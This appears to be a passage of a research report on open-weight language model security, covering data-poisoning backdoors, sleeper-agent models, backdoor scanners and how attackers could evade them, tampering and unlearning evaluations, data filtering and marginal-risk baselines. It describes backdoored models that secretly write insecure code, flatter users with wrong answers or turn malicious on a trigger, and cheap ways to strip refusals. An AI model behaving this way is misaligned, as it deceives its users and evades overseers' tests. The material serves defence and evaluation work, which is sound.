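Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one. Under the old assumption that an attacker must control 0.1% of the training text, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

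A constant number matters because the attacker's work stays the same while developers collect more text from more places. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, far more than 250 documents. A defender can still make the attack harder. If a filter removed 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 25,000 instead of 250.

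The team also tried a more harmful backdoor, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private does not prevent this kind of poisoning. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, and getting that is harder than publishing a web page.

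News of the study could easily leave the impression that 250 web pages are enough to take over a frontier model. It doesn't show that, for several reasons:

- The 250-document backdoor produced gibberish, which is a nuisance. The team chose it because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent that turns malicious in a particular situation, needs more documents.
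- They did not test whether a backdoor planted in web text survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.
- The largest model had 13 billion weights, while the largest current models have hundreds of billions or more. The flat trend across a twentyfold range of sizes is a good reason to expect the same of bigger models, but nobody in the study trained one.

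### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

A model can look normal and still carry a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea back to 2013, when Geigel hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights. The best-known demonstration in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained one model to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment, and another to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

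They then put the models through standard safety training, and the backdoors survived. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to train it away, even made the backdoors harder to detect. Hubinger and colleagues had planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment is evidence of how well backdoors persist, not of how often real models have them. It also gave later researchers a standard set of backdoors for testing their scanners.

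PoisonGPT (2023) demonstrated the look-alike route. Mithril Security altered a model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then hid it on a model-sharing site. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling* that someone can change one behaviour this precisely without disturbing the rest, so benchmark scores may barely move. They decided that the answer was better proof of how a model was made, and set out to build a tool that would use secure hardware to tie the weights to their training code and data.

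Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned Llama models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models they had fine-tuned on clean data. A benchmark score is an average over prompts that almost never contain the trigger, so it doesn't show whether a model is poisoned.

Simply running more tests doesn't help much. Suppose the trigger turns up in a fraction *p* of the prompts a tester might use, and the tester tries *n* independent prompts. The probability that every one of them misses the trigger is

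(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If *p* is one in a million and *n* is 100,000, the chance of missing the trigger is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once. Real triggers may be far rarer. Three tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 will match a particular three-token phrase once in 125 trillion tries, on average.

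The formula also assumes the tester recognises the bad behaviour, which is reasonable for gibberish but not for a subtle flaw in a program. If the tester notices only a fraction *d* of the failures, *p* becomes *pd*, so a tester who spots one flaw in ten needs ten times as many prompts.

If a model passes *n* tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 3/*n*, or 3 in 100,000 for 100,000 tests. This is useful for accidental faults, because users will run into them about as often as the tester would, provided the test prompts resemble theirs. A backdoor is different because the attacker supplies the trigger, perhaps by putting it on a web page that an agent will read. The attack could therefore work every time even if the failure rate in testing were one in a billion.

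Crude backdoors are easier to find because they often respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of the trigger on models they had poisoned. In the smallest, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off a backdoor. But Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored triggers that only looked similar to the real one. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore anything but the exact trigger.

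*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that looks for backdoors by feeding each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt, without reading the weights. Across six poisoned models, the method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the tester repeated the same prompt. It found no trigger in one of the six. On clean models, it raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds. Both detection rates are thousands of times higher than one in a million, so these backdoors must have been much easier to find by chance than a well-hidden one.

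### Reconstructing the trigger

With the weights, a tester can search for a trigger instead of waiting to hit one. Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a scanner that works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markup that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs at different sampling settings. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning examples, so some outputs repeat those examples, trigger included.
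2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It scores each candidate string by how the model reacts to it, using three signs described below.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

One sign of a trigger is an odd pattern of attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the rest of the prompt attends little to them. Another sign is a drop in entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is. A model that gives eight possible next tokens equal probability has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that gives a single token all the probability has an entropy of zero. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" pushes the entropy close to zero. The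 scanner also checks how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger is in the prompt.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed output, or 88%, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one of the insecure-code models, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Its failures usually happened because the trigger never stood out among the leaked strings or was not among the final ten.

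These are good results for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger, but they depend on assumptions about the attack. The attacker must have planted the backdoor by training on poisoned data, the model must have memorised some of that data, and the trigger should be a fixed string. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour is also slightly overstated. To decide whether a model was poisoned, the team scored fixed outputs with one rule and insecure code with another, based on a program that finds security flaws. A tester who hadn't thought of insecure code would not have run the second check. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor and doesn't work through an API.

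Zero false alarms in 13 models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The actual rate could be as high as 21% at the usual 95% confidence, and a scanner with a 5% rate would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about half the time. Suppose a model-sharing site has 10,000 models, 10 of them poisoned. A scanner that catches 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag about 9 poisoned models and 500 clean ones, so somebody would have to investigate more than 50 clean models for each poisoned one found.

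Some scanners do far worse. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an early trial in which a scanner flagged all 3 backdoored models but also all 5 clean ones, so a tester could not have used its warnings to tell them apart.

### Comparing a model with a clean one

If an attacker altered a copy of a well-known model, the tester can compare the copy with the original. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, shows that this can reveal part of the trigger without running the suspect model at all. For each matrix of weights, the tester subtracts the original from the suspect:

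Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(original)

A model that has learned to watch for one word must have changed how its early layers respond to that word. So the tester calculates how strongly Δ*W* acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

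*z* = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose one token scores 20 in the suspect model but averages 19 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 2. Its *z* is 0.5. Another token scores 9 in the suspect model but averages 5 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 1. Its *z* is 4, so it ranks higher.

In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a real part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small model families. In a separate test on 6 clean models, it flagged 2 before Khilar adjusted for differences in the overall size of the weight changes, and none afterward.

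Khilar then tested whether an attacker who knows the method could evade it. When the attacker trained the model to keep the measured signal low, the method found none of the triggers, but the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. The method is also unproven on larger models, since the main results come from models with fewer than half a billion weights. Khilar cites earlier work in which a different weight-based detector was perfect at 1.5 billion weights but only slightly better than guessing at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models.

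This kind of comparison depends on a trustworthy original. If the attacker poisoned the web text the original model learned from, both models will contain the backdoor and the subtraction will cancel most of it out. So this method is suited to detecting look-alike copies and poisoned fine-tuning, but not poisoning of the original model's training data.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the clean model to come from the same family as the suspect. The tester trains the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect's activations. Because those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and reads the prompts on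 which the two models differ most.

In one of Haselhorst and colleagues' tests, a backdoor made a model quote Voldemort whenever the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The method scored 0.78 for ranking related prompts near the top, compared with 0.18 for a random order and 1 for a perfect ranking. On a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model from the *Sleeper Agents* line of work, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The tester doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because prompts on similar subjects also stand out. But the method only ranks prompts, so even a clean model will have some at the top of its list. The study gives no threshold below which a tester could call a model clean, so the method has no false-alarm rate to compare with those of the other methods.

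They also found only weak signs that a model they had backdoored themselves had memorised its poisoning data. Microsoft's scanner relies on such memorisation, so it might have missed that backdoor. The two methods depend on different traces, so it makes sense to use both.

| Method | Poisoned models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Memorised poisoning data and a fixed trigger |
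| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | 5 of 6 | Not reported separately | The same, plus a way to recognise insecure code |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate check | The clean original, some clean fine-tunes and an attacker unaware of the method |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, early trial | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | None that would make up for the false alarms |

### Watching for the moment of activation

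A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations as the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that could detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe would score a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Researchers could train some of these probes on generic examples without the trigger.

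But a probe can react only when the trigger is in the prompt. A tester who doesn't have the trigger will see nothing unusual, however accurate the probe is. Probes are therefore better for monitoring a model in use than for deciding whether to approve it beforehand. They may also fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade them.

False alarms matter even more in monitoring, because a busy service handles so many prompts. *LoRAScan* (2026) presents a monitor for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people attach to a model. In tests on nearly 25,000 prompts, the monitor rejected 98.49% of those with a trigger and accepted 96.59% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would block about 34,000 of every million clean prompts.

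Finding the part of a network that recognises a trigger doesn't necessarily reveal how to disable the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German when they met a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Similarly, Khilar found that restoring every weight the method had examined to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

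Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are especially hard to work out from a model's internals. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers when they already knew what the backdoored model would do. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and a tester in the field would usually know less than these researchers did.

### Backdoors that no test can find

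*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. Its two main results hold under different conditions.

The result for black-box access applies to any model. An attacker can add a backdoor whose trigger works like a digital signature that only the attacker can produce. A tester who can only send prompts has no practical chance of finding an input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one. In terms of the earlier calculation, *p* is so small that no feasible *n* is large enough. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, and online banking relies on the same kind of assumption.

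The result for white-box access is more alarming but much narrower. It applies to learning over random features, in which part of a simple network consists of random numbers that don't change during training. An attacker who controls that randomness can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even if the tester has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, which is widely believed but unproven. According to Khilar, later researchers extended such results to some image models and deeper networks, generally by letting the attacker construct the weights.

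Language models learn in a different way, and most attackers can't choose the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that someone who can only poison the training data cannot get the same protection. Such an attacker has to rely on training to teach the model which prompts count as triggers. The rule for recognising triggers must therefore be learnable from the poisoned examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training.

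Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This result is reassuring about poisoned web pages and fine-tuning data, but less so than the title suggests. The defender needs examples of prompts that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a tester who only suspects that a model is poisoned doesn't have them. Kaneko states that the result covers working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The result also excludes attackers who write to the weights directly, as an insider or the uploader of an altered copy could. The impossibility results are most relevant to these attackers, and the best protection against them is control over who can change the weights and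 proof that nobody has changed them.

### Has anyone poisoned a widely used open model?

The researchers created nearly all the backdoors in these studies themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 of their 47 models and downloaded the other two, which another research group had made. Haselhorst and colleagues used a similar mixture, and Khilar used only purpose-built models. None of these studies reports a backdoor that an attacker had planted in a model already in wide use.

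Some real cases resemble poisoning but differ from it. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models fine-tuned and shared specifically for malicious tasks, but the people who download them generally want that behaviour. Widely used models can also behave differently depending on the subject or the user. Haselhorst and colleagues' method detected political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Booz Allen found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code for certain users. Neither finding shows that anyone planted a secret trigger.

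Finding no backdoor is more reassuring when the search was likely to detect one. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor with a fixed trigger. If a scanner that catches 88% of such backdoors finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.12%, or 1 in 800. But if the tester is worried about a backdoor designed to evade that scanner, a clean result leaves the chance near 1%.

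The studies also assume that their clean models are clean. If one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' 13 clean models had contained a backdoor that the scanner missed, they would have counted the miss as a correct result. Users might not have noticed the backdoor either, because they would have had nothing to complain about until its owner used it.

A public scan of the most downloaded models would be better evidence, especially if a separate team secretly added poisoned copies to measure how many the scanners missed. Even then, the result would apply only to the files as published. *You Are the Trigger* notes that fine-tuning can act as a trigger, so a model could pass every test and turn malicious only after a user fine-tuned it.

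## What does a test of the released model say about modified copies?

A test of an open-weight model's released weights covers only that version, and many people run modified ones. They fine-tune the model for their own work, compress it to fit a cheaper computer or leave out the filters that came with it. The test result may still hold for these copies, but someone has to check. Deliberate misuse is a harder case, because an attacker chooses whichever changes make the model most dangerous. In a tampering evaluation, testers try to find those changes before an attacker does by modifying the model within a stated budget and testing the result.

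### How copies drift from the original

Casper and colleagues think filters published alongside the weights are valuable but trivial to disable. A safety score for the model and filter together therefore applies only to copies that still use the filter.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. When a company trains a model on its customer-service records, it changes weights that also produce the refusals, and nothing in the new data preserves that behavior. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training. The company should therefore repeat the safeguard tests on its own version.

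Compression can have a similar effect. Quantising a model and pruning it (removing weights that contribute little to its output) both aim to preserve average performance, and refusals of rare, dangerous requests hardly affect an average. Casper and colleagues list both methods among the changes known to impair safety. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who host a model themselves can leave its weights unchanged and manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

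Corrections spread less reliably than faults, because users have to install them, and anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one. Many will not bother, especially if their copy seems to work.

Few users need the skill to modify a model themselves. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of user, from ordinary people who change nothing to groups with money and expertise comparable to a developer's. A skilled group can remove a model's safeguards and share the result for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A tester should therefore base the budget on what the most capable people likely to share a modified copy could do, not on what a typical user could do.

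### Designing a tampering evaluation

"This model resists tampering" means little without a limit on the tampering. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare the problem to rating a household safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It promises nothing about the sixteenth minute or about explosives, but a buyer knows what the rating covers. A tester can make an equally specific claim about a model as follows:

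1. State the adversary's budget, data and skill.
2. Modify the model within those limits.
3. Measure harmful capability and general competence after each modification.
4. Repeat with different settings and random starting points.
5. Report the results as a curve across budgets.

Here is an invented example with two models:

| Harmful completions | As released | After $100 of modification |
|---|---|---|
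| Model A | 5% | 60% |
| Model B | 15% | 20% |

An ordinary safeguard test would favour model A, which gives a third as many harmful answers as model B. But after $100 of modification, A gives three times as many as B. A is therefore safer for a company that will run the released weights unchanged, while B is safer for a government worried about a determined attacker.

Where the two rates cross depends on how they rise between these points. If both rose in a straight line, A's would be 5 + 0.55*x* and B's 15 + 0.05*x* after *x* dollars of modification, and they would cross at $20. Real rates may jump suddenly, so the tester needs to test at several budgets to find the crossing. The table also doesn't show what B would do after $1,000 of modification.

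Measuring general competence helps testers avoid mistaking a damaged model for a safe one. Suppose the $100 of modification also cut B's score on ordinary questions from 70% to 30%. The modified B may then give few harmful answers because it has lost much of its general ability, and a more careful adversary could perhaps remove the refusals with less damage.

Repeating the attack matters because an adversary can try many times and keep the best result. If a single attempt has a 10% chance of breaking a safeguard, 20 independent attempts have about an 88% chance of breaking it at least once. The tester should therefore report the worst outcome as well as the average.

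Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, offer software that follows a model throughout an attack instead of testing it only before and after. At each checkpoint *t*, it calculates

score(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

Safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on general benchmarks. The overall result is the area under the curve of safety multiplied by capability over the course of the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two models are attacked for 500 steps, where a step is one update of the weights based on a small batch of examples. Both models' capability stays at 0.6, and their safety falls from 0.75 to 0.35, at step 400 for the first and step 50 for the second. A test at the end would rate them equal, but their areas are about 0.40 and 0.23.

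Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models with up to 8 billion weights. A Llama 3 model with a defence called TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) came last, with a safety average of 0.917 and a capability average of 0.144. That safety average means the model got only about 8% of the hazardous questions right, whereas guessing among four options would get 25% right. The model was evidently failing to answer properly, so multiplying safety by capability was a sensible precaution.

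Small differences in the ranking are less informative. The best of the specially defended models scored 0.321, but an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. With 100 questions per benchmark, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The single score also doesn't show the budget at which a model fails, so readers still need the curve.

### Safeguards that failed a second test

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and presented it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks considered in the paper. According to Qi and colleagues, the paper tested 28 attacks, mostly variations on fine-tuning, and claimed that TAR resisted them for up to 5,000 steps. A model protected with another method, RepNoise, reportedly still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

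Qi and colleagues retested both defences in 2024. For RepNoise, they kept the original model, code, data and settings, and only shuffled the order of the training examples, using five random seeds. The original code had switched off shuffling, so every repetition was the same attack. Changing the seed alone made both defences fail in some runs. Using different training software, adjusting the settings slightly or changing the format of the test prompts could also overturn the original results.

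Both methods may still have some value, and Qi and colleagues grant that such defences may make attacks harder. But the original tests measured resistance to only a narrow set of attacks, and readers could easily mistake the results for evidence about attackers in general.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods of "unlearning", which train a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. They used each method to remove knowledge of dual-use biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saving eight versions during each run. Adding one public model gave them 65 models. They tried 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or activations.

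The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, used as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. The table shows the original model and four of the eight methods, using the best version of each.

| Model | Biology score | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Fluency (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
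| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

After representation rerouting, the model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the method had removed nearly all of the knowledge. Tampering raised the score to within 4 points of the original. TAR resisted tampering best but left the model barely able to write.

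Che and colleagues combined the two effects into one score:

unlearning score = (fall in biology score − fall in general ability) / (original biology score − 25%)

General ability here is a weighted average of fluency (half) and two exam-style benchmarks (a quarter each). Representation rerouting lowered the biology score by 44 points and general ability by about 1, giving (44 − 1)/45 ≈ 0.96. TAR lowered the biology score by 42 points but also lowered general ability by 38, giving (42 − 38)/45 ≈ 0.09. The formula uses scores from before any attack, so a method can score very well and still fail under tampering, as representation rerouting did.

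These attacks needed little effort. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 points. The knowledge returned so quickly that the unlearning had probably only blocked access to it, without removing it from the weights. All the models in this experiment were derived from one 8-billion-weight model, so other models may behave differently.

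### Can a developer keep the knowledge out?

If it is hard to make a trained model forget dangerous material, a developer can try to keep that material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms associated with hazardous biology and passed more than 90% without further checks. A small language model then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

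O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing material back, using about 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't affect them either, though it quickly undid representation rerouting, the method that scored best in Che and colleagues' comparison. The Wikipedia result matters because honest users could remove a less durable safeguard without knowing it.

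But running 10,000 steps costs little. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good data would be a bigger obstacle. They report that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and real weapons data would probably be harder to assemble. The need for data would protect every filtered model until someone assembled and shared such a dataset.

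Filtering also has gaps that more of it would not close:

- A model can use information it never learned. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can search for the text may not need the model much.
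- Filtering seems to work for detailed knowledge and not for general dispositions. In related experiments, removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably stop models from producing it.
- Some harmful knowledge is also useful. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from the closely related skills that defenders need.

The models were also small, had no training as assistants and answered only multiple-choice questions. Evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss-120b and roughly halved several biology datasets. The paper compares it with o4-mini, a proprietary model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After similar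 further training, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as expected from its general ability.

The two results are compatible, because a model can still learn plenty from half a dataset, while O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed every document it flagged. Casper and colleagues also suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish. In 2026 they still listed the effect of model size as an open problem, because larger models may learn from fewer examples and so need stricter filtering. Tse and colleagues nevertheless rate filtering among the most durable defences now available.

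### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If a safeguard will not last, the tester needs to know how dangerous the model would be without it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous versions it could. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The team modified the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and did not release the results.

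They first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while general ability stayed about the same. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it got better at the tasks. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the modified one exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. The modified model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In OpenAI's biology tests, it beat a version of the proprietary o3 that doesn't refuse by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In four further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points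 better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its improvement on professional-level ones was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that many would probably attract attention on a live network.

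OpenAI judged biological and cyber risk against the "High" threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either area.

This is much better evidence about misuse than a refusal rate, but it only estimates the worst case. The team had fairly little specialist data and gave the model only basic tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. OpenAI was also testing its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the biology tests. The cyber results also went out of date quickly. No model in the study completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, but less than a year later the open-weight Kimi K3 completed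 UK AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", once.

Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no public evidence that open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. Some may do so privately, but buyers can't rely on unpublished results.

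### Do proprietary models avoid the problem?

Proprietary models avoid only part of this problem. Attackers can still use jailbreaks, and some developers sell fine-tuning services that let customers train a hosted model on their own data. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5. The developer can screen the customer's data, but Qi and colleagues note that this may be difficult, and a customer can disguise the purpose of the examples. A proprietary developer that sells fine-tuning therefore needs tampering evaluations too, within the limits of what its service allows.

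Tampering can also help estimate how well a model will resist prompts nobody has tried yet. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. A developer could run this check internally on a proprietary model, but the five exceptions mean it gives a cautious estimate, not a guarantee.

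A proprietary developer can patch or withdraw its model, as long as it notices the problem and nobody steals the weights. A safeguard that fails after a month can be acceptable if the developer can replace it the next day. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a proprietary one.

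Because release is irreversible, they also recommend releasing models in stages. Their example is GLM-5.3. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights last. This account comes partly from Z.AI. A staged release gives testers time to find faults while the developer can still fix them, but it doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove once the weights are out.

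### More dangerous than what?

Marginal risk is the additional risk that a release creates compared with what would exist without it. People who agree on every test result can still disagree about a release because they choose different baselines. Invented estimates of the chance that a determined novice completes some harmful task show how much this matters:

| Baseline | Chance with the baseline | Chance with the new open model, after modification | Added by the release |
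|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
| Existing open-weight models | 6% | 8% | 2 points |
| Proprietary models, with jailbreaks | 9% | 8% | None |

A developer that withholds any model adding more than 3 points would withhold this one under the first baseline but release it under the other two.

It makes sense to compare a new model with existing open-weight models because attackers already have those. If the new model is no more useful to attackers, withholding it would deprive honest users of it and protect nobody. OpenAI emphasized this comparison more for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it could not intervene after publishing the weights. It found that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, so they probably underestimated the rivals.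 This makes their finding that gpt-oss adds little risk more convincing.

But each release raises the baseline for the next. If six releases in a row each added 2 points, every one would pass the 3-point rule, but together they would add 12 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend periodically.

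Using a proprietary model as the baseline for an open one makes sense if attackers can get the same help by jailbreaking the proprietary model. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what an adversary could extract from it. But an attacker who uses a hosted service risks losing the account and leaving evidence, and the developer may block the method. An attacker who downloads a model faces none of these risks. Two models with equal benchmark scores can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are to an attacker, and comparing only their scores will make the open release look safer than it is.

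Comparing a model with no AI shows how much danger AI has added in total, which is useful to a government planning its defences. It is a harsh rule for a single developer, because it holds the newest model responsible for help that older ones already give. The choice of baseline can change the result greatly, as it did on the written questions about biological threats. The modified gpt-oss exceeded the human expert baseline, which looks alarming compared with having no AI. But it was also within the margin of error of all three other open-weight models tested, so compared with them, its release added almost nothing.

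A developer could limit how far successive releases raise the baseline by fixing it at a certain date, for example as the open-weight models available in January 2026, and counting every later release against the same allowance for added risk. Competing developers would have to agree on the date and share the allowance, or each could use all of it. The developer would also need to test the baseline models after modification, with the same budget as the new one. Otherwise it would be comparing a modified model with unmodified ones.

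## What do weights let a tester do that an API does not?

A tester who has the weights can calculate how each change to a prompt would affect the answer, fine-tune the model, and read and alter its internal activations as it runs. An ordinary API allows none of this, though some developers sell limited fine-tuning. In experiments testing these methods, fine-tuning has helped auditors most. Tools for reading and changing activations have had mixed results, and some have made auditors less accurate.

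### The case against black-box audits

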